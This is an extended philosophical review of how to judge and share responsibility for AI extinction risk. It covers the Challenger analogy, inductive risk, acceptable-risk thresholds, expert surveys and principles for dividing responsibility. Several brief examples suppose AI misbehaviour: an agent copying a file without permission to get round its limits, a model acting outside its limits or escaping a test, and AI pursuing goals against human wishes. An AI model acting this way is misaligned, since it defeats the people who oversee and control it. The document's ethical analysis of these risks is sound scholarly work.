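Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, failed because of the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. The managers agreed at first, but after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, they overruled the engineers.

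Price draws some rules of thumb from experience with such dangers: decision makers should listen to the experts, expect to dislike what they hear, and be wary when people with something to lose attack the experts' motives. *Nature*'s editors had compared the warnings about AI to "a magician's sleight of hand" that helped technology companies. The comparison with *Challenger* fits rather badly here, because Thiokol's managers approved the launch despite Boisjoly's memo, whereas some of the people who gave the warning about AI in 2023 ran the companies that kept developing it.

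Price acknowledged other differences. Boisjoly and his colleagues had worked on the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody had yet built the AI that researchers feared. NASA and Thiokol also had people whose job was to assess the engineers' advice, so it is clear who should have got the decision right. Price argued that no institution yet had that job for AI, and that until one did, the responsibility fell on every institution and individual able to influence the discussion, including *Nature* as the world's leading scientific journal.

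Price himself draws this link to responsibility. The responsibility is forward-looking and comes from influence, since *Nature* had done nothing to create the danger. It should shrink as governments give official bodies the power to assess AI systems. The same reasoning applies to research centres, newspapers and well-known philosophers who raise the alarm, because they also influence the discussion.

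NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. Price proposes commercial aviation as a better standard for acceptable risk. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, and arrives at about one accident per 10 million flights. His assumptions give about one in 12 million, but his figure is close enough for what he calls "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

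Price's limit has bigger problems than the rounding. The airline figure is a risk per flight, but he doesn't say whether his limit applies to each AI model, each year or the whole future of AI. A plane crash also kills perhaps a hundred people, whereas human extinction would kill eight billion. To keep expected deaths per AI model as low as those per flight, the limit would have to be about one in a million billion, and nobody could show that any powerful technology met it.

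None of this does much to support *Nature*'s position. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is a million times Price's limit. Even if Ord's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times that limit.

### Being wrong in two ways

Price takes his view of scientists' responsibilities from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) builds on inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Accepting a false hypothesis is a false positive error, and rejecting a true one is a false negative error. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas argues that they should consider what would happen if they were wrong.

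She illustrates this with experiments on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must choose how much more cancer the exposed animals must have before they blame the chemical. A stricter standard gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Researchers can't tell from statistics alone which error is worse. If regulators rely on the results, a false negative may leave people exposed to a poison, and a false positive may impose pointless costs on industry.

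A little algebra connects this to Price's bar. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *N* the cost of a false negative and *F* the cost of a false positive. Dismissing the danger is the better choice only if *p* × *N* is less than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

*p* < *F* / (*F* + *N*)

If sending home a patient with a heart attack is 999 times as bad as giving a healthy patient an unnecessary test, doctors should test everyone whose chance of a heart attack is above one in a thousand. This is the right policy even though nearly all the tests will come back negative. Price quotes a passage from Douglas's *Rejecting the ideal of value-free science* (2007) that contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts, which acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

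Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, had argued that scientists should leave weighing the consequences of error to the people who use their results. Douglas replies that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so a mistaken statement can do damage. Scientists also make many choices that no official sees, such as how to classify ambiguous data. If they ignored the predictable consequences of error, she argues, they would be claiming an exemption from moral responsibility for their work.

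MacGillivray (2019) defends a more traditional division of labour, in which risk assessors aim only to describe the world correctly and values come in openly when somebody decides what to do. For AI this seems the better practice wherever a forecaster can give a number: someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent should say so and leave others to argue that this is too much. But Douglas's point about hidden choices still applies. When an AI agent copies a file without permission, its testers have to record this as either a mistake or an attempt to get round its limits, and a regulator may see only the totals.

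In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, Stephen John argues that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to public communication. One reason to agree is that the public includes people with very different values, so no single weighing of the errors will suit them all. Perhaps, then, scientists who address the public should assert only what they have established to a high standard. Under that rule, *Nature* should announce neither that AI threatens humanity nor that the threat is imaginary, because nobody has established either claim to that standard.

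### From one in a million to one in fifty

A risk can sometimes be acceptable even though it was right not to ignore it. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead in July 1945. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recounts the episode as a precedent for AI companies' decisions and asks how large a risk of extinction anyone could reasonably accept.

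Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a lifting bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if the chance were 10⁻³⁰, Häggström wouldn't object, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. He thinks the same goes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released the day after the date on his essay. In his view, some risk of the model ending civilisation must be acceptable, and the highest acceptable risk must be above 10⁻³⁰.

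A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but he does not declare the risk impermissible on that calculation alone. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have long disputed whether this is a sound way to decide.

The method gives absurd results once it counts future people, as in the longtermist calculations that Müller and Spielkamp distrust. Some of Bostrom's estimates assume that humanity settles other galaxies or runs human minds on computers. On those estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected lives lost, so nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight without treating them as decisive. He leaves future generations out of his argument because he considers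 a threat to everyone now alive reason enough to act.

Häggström turns to a limit proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rather than deriving one. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström presents this 2 per cent as the risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development. That changes the bargain, because Aaronson's definition guarantees answers that real AI development might not provide.

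Aaronson has also used 2 per cent as an estimate of the danger itself, as distinct from the danger he would tolerate. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had reached it by taking the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might (about 2.2 per cent). He limited the estimate to scenarios like the paperclip maximiser and gave a much higher probability to catastrophes in which AI plays some part. Whether that higher probability exceeds his Faust parameter depends on how many of those catastrophes would have happened without AI.

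Häggström keeps his own limit to himself, except to say that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

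| Releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 87% |

Häggström's remark that humanity would more likely be extinct than alive "after a few dozen releases" is therefore correct on this assumption. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700. Extinction would affect everyone whichever company caused it, so a release by one company reduces the risk the others can safely take.

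The total risk reaches one half after 35 releases only if the releases are independent, meaning that each carries a 2 per cent risk however well the earlier ones have gone. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that current training methods are badly flawed, in which case each release has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise every release is safe. The first release still carries a 2 per cent risk, but the total after 35 releases is only about 10 per cent, because each harmless release is evidence that the methods are sound. The total could also rise faster than the table suggests, since later models are more capable and a clean record with weaker ones may be a poor guide to them.

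### Pascal's mugging and missing data

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand attention by inventing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a vast reward. However unlikely you think this is, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Price's rule might likewise forbid almost everything.

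Price replies that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, and that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". The first reply is sound, because Stuart Russell, unlike a mugger who offers only his word, gives reasons that others can check. The second depends on where the probabilities come from. Price cites a 2021 survey of people who worked on long-term risks from AI, who are unlikely to have chosen that work if they thought the risk negligible.

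A broader survey gives lower figures, though they are still far above Price's bar. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, thousands of AI researchers answered questions about human extinction in 2023, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

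Dietterich could well be right that the questions pushed the answers up, and people asked for a percentage may also write 5 when they mean only "unlikely". But if the true risk were as low as one in 10 million, an answer of 5 per cent would be 500,000 times too high. If the answers are even roughly right, nobody needs a special principle to take the danger seriously, because a one in twenty chance of extinction exceeds almost any threshold. Price's principle matters most for sceptics who would put the risk at, say, one in ten thousand and dismiss it for that reason.

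It is also fair to object that none of these figures is based on data. Price answers that the difference from *Challenger* is one of degree, since Boisjoly had no large statistical trials either. He adds that people often have to act on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference in degree is considerable, since the engineers could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it.

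A lack of data can mislead people in either direction. In 2009 Aaronson said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he thought he was being suitably uncertain. He later regretted placing the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. But ignorance isn't evidence of catastrophe either. There are countless other imaginable disasters that nobody can strictly disprove, so a danger needs some positive argument to clear even a low bar for being taken seriously. The control argument has gaps, but it at least describes how things could go wrong.

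### The price of a false alarm

Price says much more about wrongly dismissing a danger than about wrongly raising the alarm, but *F* in the formula above isn't always small. Aaronson's example is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists felt sure they were saving the world, but in his view they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause today's climate crisis. A mistaken campaign against AI might also deprive people of medicines or help with other dangers.

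The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. An article in *Nature* takes up a few pages, while a worldwide ban on AI research could be enormously expensive. Discussing a danger should therefore require a much lower probability than banning its source. This supports Price against the editors, who used their headline to tell people to stop talking, but it also means his principle doesn't by itself justify a ban.

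False alarms can also reduce public trust. In early 2023, after Microsoft's chatbot declared its love for a reporter, Aaronson worried about "crying wolf". He thought that if experts called every rude or strange reply a dangerous failure of alignment, the public would soon stop taking such warnings seriously. He wanted to reserve such terms for cases in which somebody suffered harm or got help with something like fraud.

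If scholars warn of catastrophes that are unlikely, many of their warnings will come to nothing. If experts warn of a hundred unrelated disasters, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, on average only one will happen, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. Even if none does, every expert could have been right about the odds. Whether the public still trusts them afterwards probably depends on whether they gave those odds or said that disaster was coming.

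Fear of looking foolish may also keep experts quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. AI researchers showed the same reluctance, and it was stronger when a person would be warning alone or when the risk was speculative. An expert's silence is therefore weak evidence that the expert sees no danger. By mid-2023, however, so many researchers had signed public warnings about AI that nobody had to warn alone, and some may have been more afraid of seeming complacent than alarmist.

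Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This would protect a junior researcher with an unwelcome finding, but make it harder to hold anyone accountable for exaggerating.

### What academics owe the public

Academics also seem to have a duty not to overstate the danger, which follows from the same reasoning as the duty not to dismiss it. Douglas holds that the consequences of error help determine how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence. A philosopher may therefore call a 1 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, but she may not report it as 10 per cent to make governments act. She also should not present a survey of guesses as a measurement.

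Journals could meet both duties quite easily. *Nature*'s editors could have written that experts disagree about extinction, that nobody has shown the risk to be negligible, and that present harms need action now. Price thinks national academies and respected journals are well placed to stand back from a noisy argument and remind everyone how risk management works. He wants them to address both sides, which should include people who exaggerate.

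Some academics may also have a duty to speak up. In Justice Everywhere's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*, the philosopher Alexandru Volacu compares political philosophers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there, though he lost them across the street. Volacu thinks they neglect AI because universities reward them for publishing in narrow fields they already know, and because many of them dislike uncertainty so much that they design thought experiments to remove it.

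Volacu thinks these scholars are well trained for the subject, because they study how institutions should work and are good at spotting what is objectionable in a proposed arrangement. Many of them have secure, publicly funded jobs, so they can speak more independently than officials or companies. They could write about present policy, such as biased predictive policing, about what happens to economies and democracies as AI takes over jobs, and about extinction. The political theorist Mathias Risse wants them to prepare for technological developments as these become likely, and regards existential risks as "too bombastic in scope to allow for conclusive validation". Volacu answers that the stakes are too high to dismiss existential risks for that reason.

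Volacu is right that a claim can deserve study before anyone can validate it, but political philosophers have no special skill at estimating the probability that AI will kill everyone. If they follow Price's advice to listen to the experts, they should leave that estimate to others and work on questions the experts can't settle, such as how much risk is too much and who may accept it for everyone else. Volacu adds that the duty may fall on the profession as a whole and not on each member. A specialist in voting theory could then continue that work if enough colleagues took up AI, but someone would have to check that they had.

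## How responsibility for the future of AI should be shared out

When a duty belongs to a whole profession, it is unclear what any one member should do, and each may leave the work to the others. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with AI, because companies, governments, researchers and the public can all affect how it develops. Persson, a philosopher, and Hedlund, a political scientist, looked for a solution in climate ethics, where people have long argued about who should cut emissions and who should pay to adapt.

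They took five principles from that debate: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They asked whether each could apply to AI and whom it would pick out, without trying to decide which is best. Their goal was AI development that is beneficial, safe and democratic, and existential risk is only one of the dangers they mention. Applying the principles to extinction therefore goes beyond their argument, and it changes some of the answers.

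Persson and Hedlund use a single scheme to share responsibility among people and organisations. They doubt that a company can be responsible in the deepest sense, since it isn't conscious, but they think it is useful to treat companies and states as responsible, as the law already does. A single scheme leads to awkward comparisons, such as between a state's needs and a shopper's. But money already moves between people, companies and states through wages, prices and taxes, and they see no reason why responsibility should be less flexible.

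### Effectiveness and ability

Under the effectiveness principle, responsibility should go to whoever can do most to achieve the goal. For example, it would go to ten engineers at an AI company who could close a dangerous security hole in a week, rather than to ten thousand customers who could only spend that week reading about it. The principle needs little change to apply to a harm that hasn't happened yet, because people can compare the likely effects of different actions in advance. Persson and Hedlund conclude that big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich countries should probably carry more responsibility than most individuals. They don't settle whether excluding individuals completely would be more effective, a question that also divides environmental ethicists.

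How responsibility should be shared depends on the goal, because effectiveness is only valuable as a means to something else. Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a project by two researchers to compare divisions of responsibility by their effects on safety, democracy and the promotion of AI. A small committee of engineers might do well on safety and badly on democracy. A division that seems efficient may also fail if the people affected think it grossly unfair, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to care about fairness.

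The ability principle assigns responsibility according to knowledge, money, control and political influence, and usually picks out the same powerful organisations. It also limits the other four principles, because nobody can have a responsibility to do what they cannot do, which philosophers call "ought implies can". The reverse, "can implies ought", is false as a general rule, since being able to build a weapon is no reason to build it. But Persson and Hedlund think it holds to some degree when people already agree that a task needs doing and are only asking who should do it. They would still weigh the burden on the most able people, who might otherwise end up with an unreasonable share of the work and of the influence.

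The abilities that matter depend on the danger. If the danger is losing control of a very capable system, the relevant skill is mostly technical. If it is damage that builds up across banks, hospitals and elections, people who understand those institutions are just as important. Persson and Hedlund don't discuss these framings, but they say that knowledge of ethics, political science or development studies could matter as much as knowledge of the technology.

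### Desert

The principle of desert gives people the responsibility they have earned by their past conduct. In climate ethics, for example, a country that has emitted a great deal may owe more of the clean-up. Nobody is guilty of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so Persson and Hedlund replace harm done with risk created, and benefits delivered with potential benefits created. A company that trains a dangerous model then has a special responsibility before the model hurts anyone, much as a driver carrying explosives through a town has special duties before any accident.

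The adapted principle assigns extra responsibility to companies, governments and people who work with AI. Because creating potential benefits also increases responsibility, a developer can't reduce its share by pointing to the medicines its models may discover. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether an AI engineer's extra responsibility extends to her private life, including what she should buy or how she should vote.

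Investigators can measure past emissions, but they can only estimate a risk of extinction, and the estimates differ enormously. This matters less when dividing responsibility, because if a developer's share is the risk it creates divided by the risk all developers create, overestimating every risk a hundredfold leaves the shares unchanged. The size of the total risk still affects how much anyone has to do. Shares are also harder to calculate in a race, because a company that hurries may add to the risk its rivals create as well as its own.

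### Equality and need

The philosopher Peter Singer suggested equality as the natural starting point for sharing responsibility for the climate, with departures only for good reasons. Persson and Hedlund distinguish equal shares of responsibility from shares that lead to a more equal spread of something else, such as the risks and benefits of AI. They think fully equal shares are unrealistic while knowledge, money and power are so unequal. The second version is already forward-looking, so it needs no adaptation. They predict that bringing more groups into decisions about AI would add perspectives and probably spread its risks and benefits more evenly. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

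Extinction would harm everyone equally, since everyone would die, so inequality can't be the reason to prevent it. There is an unfair inequality beforehand, though, when a company's owners collect the profits from a dangerous system while everyone else shares the risk.

For the need principle, Persson and Hedlund interpret need as vulnerability to the effects of AI. Some climate ethicists say the people most at risk should protect themselves, but more often they hold that people already in need should carry less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund also consider a version of Karl Marx's slogan about abilities and needs, in which those most able to guide AI should do so for the benefit of those most vulnerable to it. But they don't want the vulnerable only to receive help. They argue that need supports giving some responsibility to individuals, who are typically more vulnerable than organisations,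 and more to the most vulnerable individuals.

The framing also affects how much people differ in need. If an uncontrollable AI killed everyone, all living people would be about equally vulnerable, so their needs would barely differ. Future people would lose their chance to exist, but they can't take on responsibility now. If societies broke down gradually, people's needs would differ much more, because a family without savings would suffer long before a rich one.

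### One case, five answers

In a hypothetical case, a large developer is training a model that might be able to break into the software that runs power grids. A regulator can order a delay but employs few engineers. A university researcher has designed a better test for dangerous hacking abilities. A citizen uses the developer's chatbot and depends on a dialysis machine at home. Persson and Hedlund don't grade particular actors, so the entries below apply their principles and are open to dispute.

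| Principle | Developer | Regulator | Researcher | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Large: can change or stop the model | Large: can bind every developer | Medium: one good test could help everyone | Small |
| Equality (equal shares) | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Equality (equal outcomes) | Large | Large | Medium | Medium: knows how a blackout would affect patients |
| Desert | Large: creates the risk | Small, unless it approves the model carelessly | Small | Very small |
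| Need | Small | Small | Small | Large: a blackout could kill her |
| Ability | Large | Medium: has power but little expertise | Medium: has expertise but little power | Small, but could grow |

Effectiveness, desert and ability all give the developer a large share of responsibility, and Persson and Hedlund likewise found that these three principles favour giving more responsibility to big actors. Their agreement supports this conclusion less strongly than agreement among independent principles would, because all three partly track power over AI development.

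The principles of ability and desert can also assign responsibility to different parties. A small start-up might create a serious risk that it has no means of removing, while the owner of its data centre did much less to create the risk but could switch the system off. The ability principle implies that the owner should act, and the desert principle implies that the start-up should bear as much of the cost as it can. Both principles can be followed here, because one organisation can do the work and the other can pay for it.

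### No responsibility without influence

One of Persson and Hedlund's main results is that responsibility for something requires matching influence over it. They imagine an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the association's finances but forbids it to make any decisions about money. They call this arrangement immoral and irrational. An AI company would make the same mistake if it told a safety team to prevent dangerous releases but gave the team no power to delay one.

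They therefore warn that giving vulnerable and underrepresented groups less responsibility can serve as an excuse to deny them a say. If people with responsibility must have influence, giving these groups more responsibility empowers them. The climate argument for sparing the poor thus doesn't fully apply to AI, because a poor country excused from guiding AI may lose its say in decisions, whereas one excused from paying for emission cuts loses nothing.

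The warning is about politics and doesn't follow from the principle alone. Even if people must have influence to be responsible, they can have influence without being responsible. A patient can refuse an operation without being responsible for performing it, and a village can have the right to reject a chemical plant without having to inspect it. Governments could therefore give affected people influence over AI without giving them the job of making it safe. The warning is still justified, because governments don't always do this, and officials who see a group as having no part in the work may easily forget to consult it.

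Persson and Hedlund worry, conversely, that giving powerful groups more responsibility for AI will increase their already considerable influence. Whether it does depends on the kind of responsibility. A company needs a great deal of discretion if it is responsible for deciding which risks are acceptable, whereas being responsible for letting inspectors in and obeying their orders gives it more duties and less freedom. Lawmakers can therefore demand more of the strongest companies without giving them more power.

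### Helping people become able to act

Persson and Hedlund's other main result concerns people who ought, for independent reasons, to have a responsibility but lack the ability to carry it. Because abilities can change, others must help these people gain the ability, and the people themselves may have a duty to learn.

This is consistent with "ought implies can", even though it concerns a responsibility that people can't yet carry, because they can be given the means before the responsibility begins. The regulator in the example can't judge the developer's hacking tests today, so it has no responsibility to do so today. But if it ought to be judging them next year, lawmakers ought to give it money now to hire engineers. Likewise, if patients ought to have a part in decisions about the power grid, somebody should give them time, independent advice and an explanation they can follow.

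Persson and Hedlund say that everyone shares the duty to help increase other people's ability, and they mention governments and other institutions in particular. This responsibility also has to be divided up, and their own ability principle provides a reasonable way to do it, which is to have those with money and knowledge do most of the work. However, while an AI company may be the best informed about its own model, citizens who learn about the model's dangers only from the company are not in a good position to judge the company.

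Training people also takes time, and AI may develop faster than they can learn. If a dangerous system could be ready in two years, a ten-year plan to educate the public won't prevent it. The developers and officials who can act now would have to do so while others learn. This weakens the case for waiting until responsibility is fairly shared, but it doesn't remove the duty to share it more fairly later.

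### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who was responsible for addressing the risks from AI and who was most vulnerable to them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

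For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor:

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of AI for particular uses
- deployers, who put AI into products or use it within an organisation
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power or data
- governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- affected stakeholders, meaning people whom AI affects even if they don't use it

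Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by three components. Obligation is how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk, capability is whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Causal influence differs from influence in Persson and Hedlund's sense, which means having a say. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a combination of how exposed an actor is to a risk and how badly it would suffer.

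On a scale from 1 to 5, the median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 for general-purpose developers and governance actors on nearly all the risks, and 2 or 3 for affected stakeholders on most of them. The median vulnerability rating was 4 or 5 for users and affected stakeholders on nearly all the risks, typically 3 or 4 for developers, and mostly 2 for infrastructure providers.

It is normal for the people in danger to be different from the people responsible. Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers are the most vulnerable when an aeroplane fails, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent the failure. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make them do so. Saeri and colleagues found that such arrangements for AI are new or missing, which leaves the responsible organisations under little pressure to act.

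The definition partly determines the pattern of the ratings. It includes capability, which is close to the ability principle, and causal influence, which is close to desert in Persson and Hedlund's adapted sense, but it does not include equality or need. People with few technical skills who did little to cause a risk were therefore always likely to score low.

The experts also gave a single rating for responsibility as a whole, a limitation Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one expert would rate affected people 4 for obligation, 1 for capability and 1 for causal influence, while another would rate them 2 for each. Both might report an overall 2, and the published medians can't show that they disagree. The first expert thinks affected people ought to take a leading part but can't, in which case Persson and Hedlund would say that others must help them. The second thinks affected people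 have only a minor part to play.

Some panellists disagreed with the majority. One thought users should carry more responsibility than developers of general-purpose AI, and argued that if society holds knife makers responsible for stabbings, they will make only blunt knives. Another argued that a company deploying AI has the main responsibility for protecting privacy, because it decides what data to send to the model and how long to keep it. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values and that more data wouldn't resolve it. By the same reasoning, agreement among experts is good evidence of what developers can do, but much weaker evidence of what anyone should do.

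Among panellists who gave their type of employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent at leading AI companies. Researchers were not one of the seven kinds of actor, so a panel made up largely of researchers could not rate its own profession. Only two of the panellists who gave their region came from Africa.

Most of the disasters in the study would be far smaller than extinction. The experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people (about one in every 8,000) or caused at least $100 billion in financial losses. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates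 of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but the panel's 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The responsibility ratings may still carry over to existential risk. Developers have an even greater advantage over ordinary people when the task is to control a system more capable than humans. This is less clear for accumulated damage, where deployers and the institutions that come to depend on AI might deserve a larger share of the responsibility.

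### Influence as a reason for responsibility

In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people with some influence over AI about who should be responsible for making its development safe and democratic. The interviewees worked at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. Their views differed, but influence emerged as an important reason for giving someone responsibility. Several also thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require.

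This second habit is useful because accountability depends on things people can check, such as a safety test. Persson and Hedlund suggested in their earlier article that responsibility may need more specific goals to be effective.

Hedlund and Persson chose people for their influence, so those who named influence as a basis for responsibility were accepting some of that responsibility themselves. That counts in their favour, since they could have passed it to someone else. But the same principle could also help them keep their position. If influence brings responsibility and responsibility requires influence, people who have both can keep using each to justify the other, while people who have neither remain excluded. The principles of equality and need can break this circle because they give reasons to include people who have no influence yet.

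### Whether affected people should share the work

The Delphi panel and Persson and Hedlund seem to disagree about how much responsibility affected people should have. One panellist wrote that these people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Persson and Hedlund fear that making them less responsible will give others an excuse to ignore them.

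Both fears are reasonable. Persson and Hedlund themselves say that forward-looking responsibility can easily become backward-looking responsibility when somebody fails. If officials made the dialysis patient partly responsible for the safety of the grid, the developer could later say that she should have bought a generator, which is the kind of excuse the panellist wants to prevent. But if officials gave her no responsibility, they might never learn how many patients depend on the grid at home.

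In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) takes a position between the two. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system, including its victims, shares responsibility for changing it. Young was not mainly concerned with blame or punishment. On her view, responsibility varies with a person's position and power to act. Victims have first-hand knowledge and a strong motive for change, but they often have little power and frequently need help from people who are better off.

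Buddeberg applies this to the workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data used to train AI. Many have very short contracts and earn barely enough to live on, or less. They know more about these conditions than most users do, but a company can easily replace a worker who complains. It would be cruel to demand that such a worker protest alone, and Buddeberg says workers can succeed only collectively. Her main concern is injustice, but she also extends shared responsibility to AI's physical dangers, including existential threats from its military use.

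She also takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that everyone shares responsibility for uncovering problems and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. This suits existential risk rather well, because most citizens can ask which institution is checking a company that says it has aligned its AI system, even though hardly any could align one themselves. Price made a similar point about who should assess warnings of an AI catastrophe.

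If everyone shares a responsibility, nobody may carry it out, as in the problem of many hands. Saeri and colleagues therefore want the primary responsibility to stay with general-purpose developers and governance actors, while others add further layers of protection. Persson and Hedlund could accept this if affected people also had a real say. How much say they should have, and whether they should be able to refuse the risk altogether, are questions about democratic consent. At the very least, a dialysis patient shouldn't have to test an AI model herself, but if it fails she should be able to report it to someone who is obliged to answer her.

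## What developers and AI experts owe

If a failed AI model cut off the dialysis patient's electricity, the people who built it would probably be best able to tell her why. Hedlund and Persson argued in 2022 that AI experts also have a forward-looking responsibility for effects well beyond the code they write. They use "AI experts" to mean people with first-hand technical knowledge, such as computer scientists, programmers and engineers, at companies or universities. They want these experts to steer AI towards a safe and democratic society, and they define safety as the survival of sentient life, including human life, so the responsibility they describe includes preventing extinction.

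Hedlund and Persson base this responsibility on capacity, position and influence. Capacity is the ability to change the future for the better, and position means being in the right place to do so, like a passer-by who sees someone fall. An engineer training a model usually has both, while a retired engineer may have only the capacity. Influence is a necessary condition, as it is in their work on how to share responsibility. Some experts have influence as government advisers. They don't make the final decisions, but Hedlund and Persson hold them morally responsible for what they recommend. Others have influence through their daily work, because the design of a product can affect how millions of people behave.

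The responsibility extends to harm from products that work as intended. Someone who distrusts vaccines may search for "vaccination" and get results that discourage it, because the search engine has adapted to that person's earlier searches. Such results could be bad for public health. Hedlund and Persson think experts should make a reasonable effort to foresee such effects, even if no law requires it and their managers don't ask for it.

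### Recklessness and negligence

A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's safety. Some risks are justified, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital. A negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have known about. An engineer who knows that a model tends to act outside its limits, and connects it to the internet anyway to save a day's work, is reckless. If she never checks whether it is connected, she is negligent.

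Outsiders can rarely tell what an expert should have foreseen, so an expert might escape responsibility by claiming ignorance. Hedlund and Persson answer that she may have had a duty to find out. They also suspect that some companies overlook side effects that don't affect their profits. Insiders can help by making information public. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified in 2021 that the company's leaders knew its algorithms did harm and had misled the public about it. Hedlund and Persson regard both her disclosure and Twitter's publication of a study of political bias in its own algorithm as examples of forward-looking responsibility.

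A single programmer often writes a small piece of a large system and can't foresee what the whole will do. Hedlund and Persson therefore treat AI experts as a profession with a collective responsibility for the consequences it could foresee. People choose a profession and accept its duties along with its powers, and its members together know far more than any one of them. But Hedlund and Persson count what members would know if they shared everything, and AI companies keep a great deal secret. Engineers at ten rival companies might each know of one model that had escaped from a test, and nobody would see the pattern. There is also no general body that can stop an AI expert from practising, as there is for doctors. The profession would probably need ways to share warnings and discipline its members before it could carry this responsibility.

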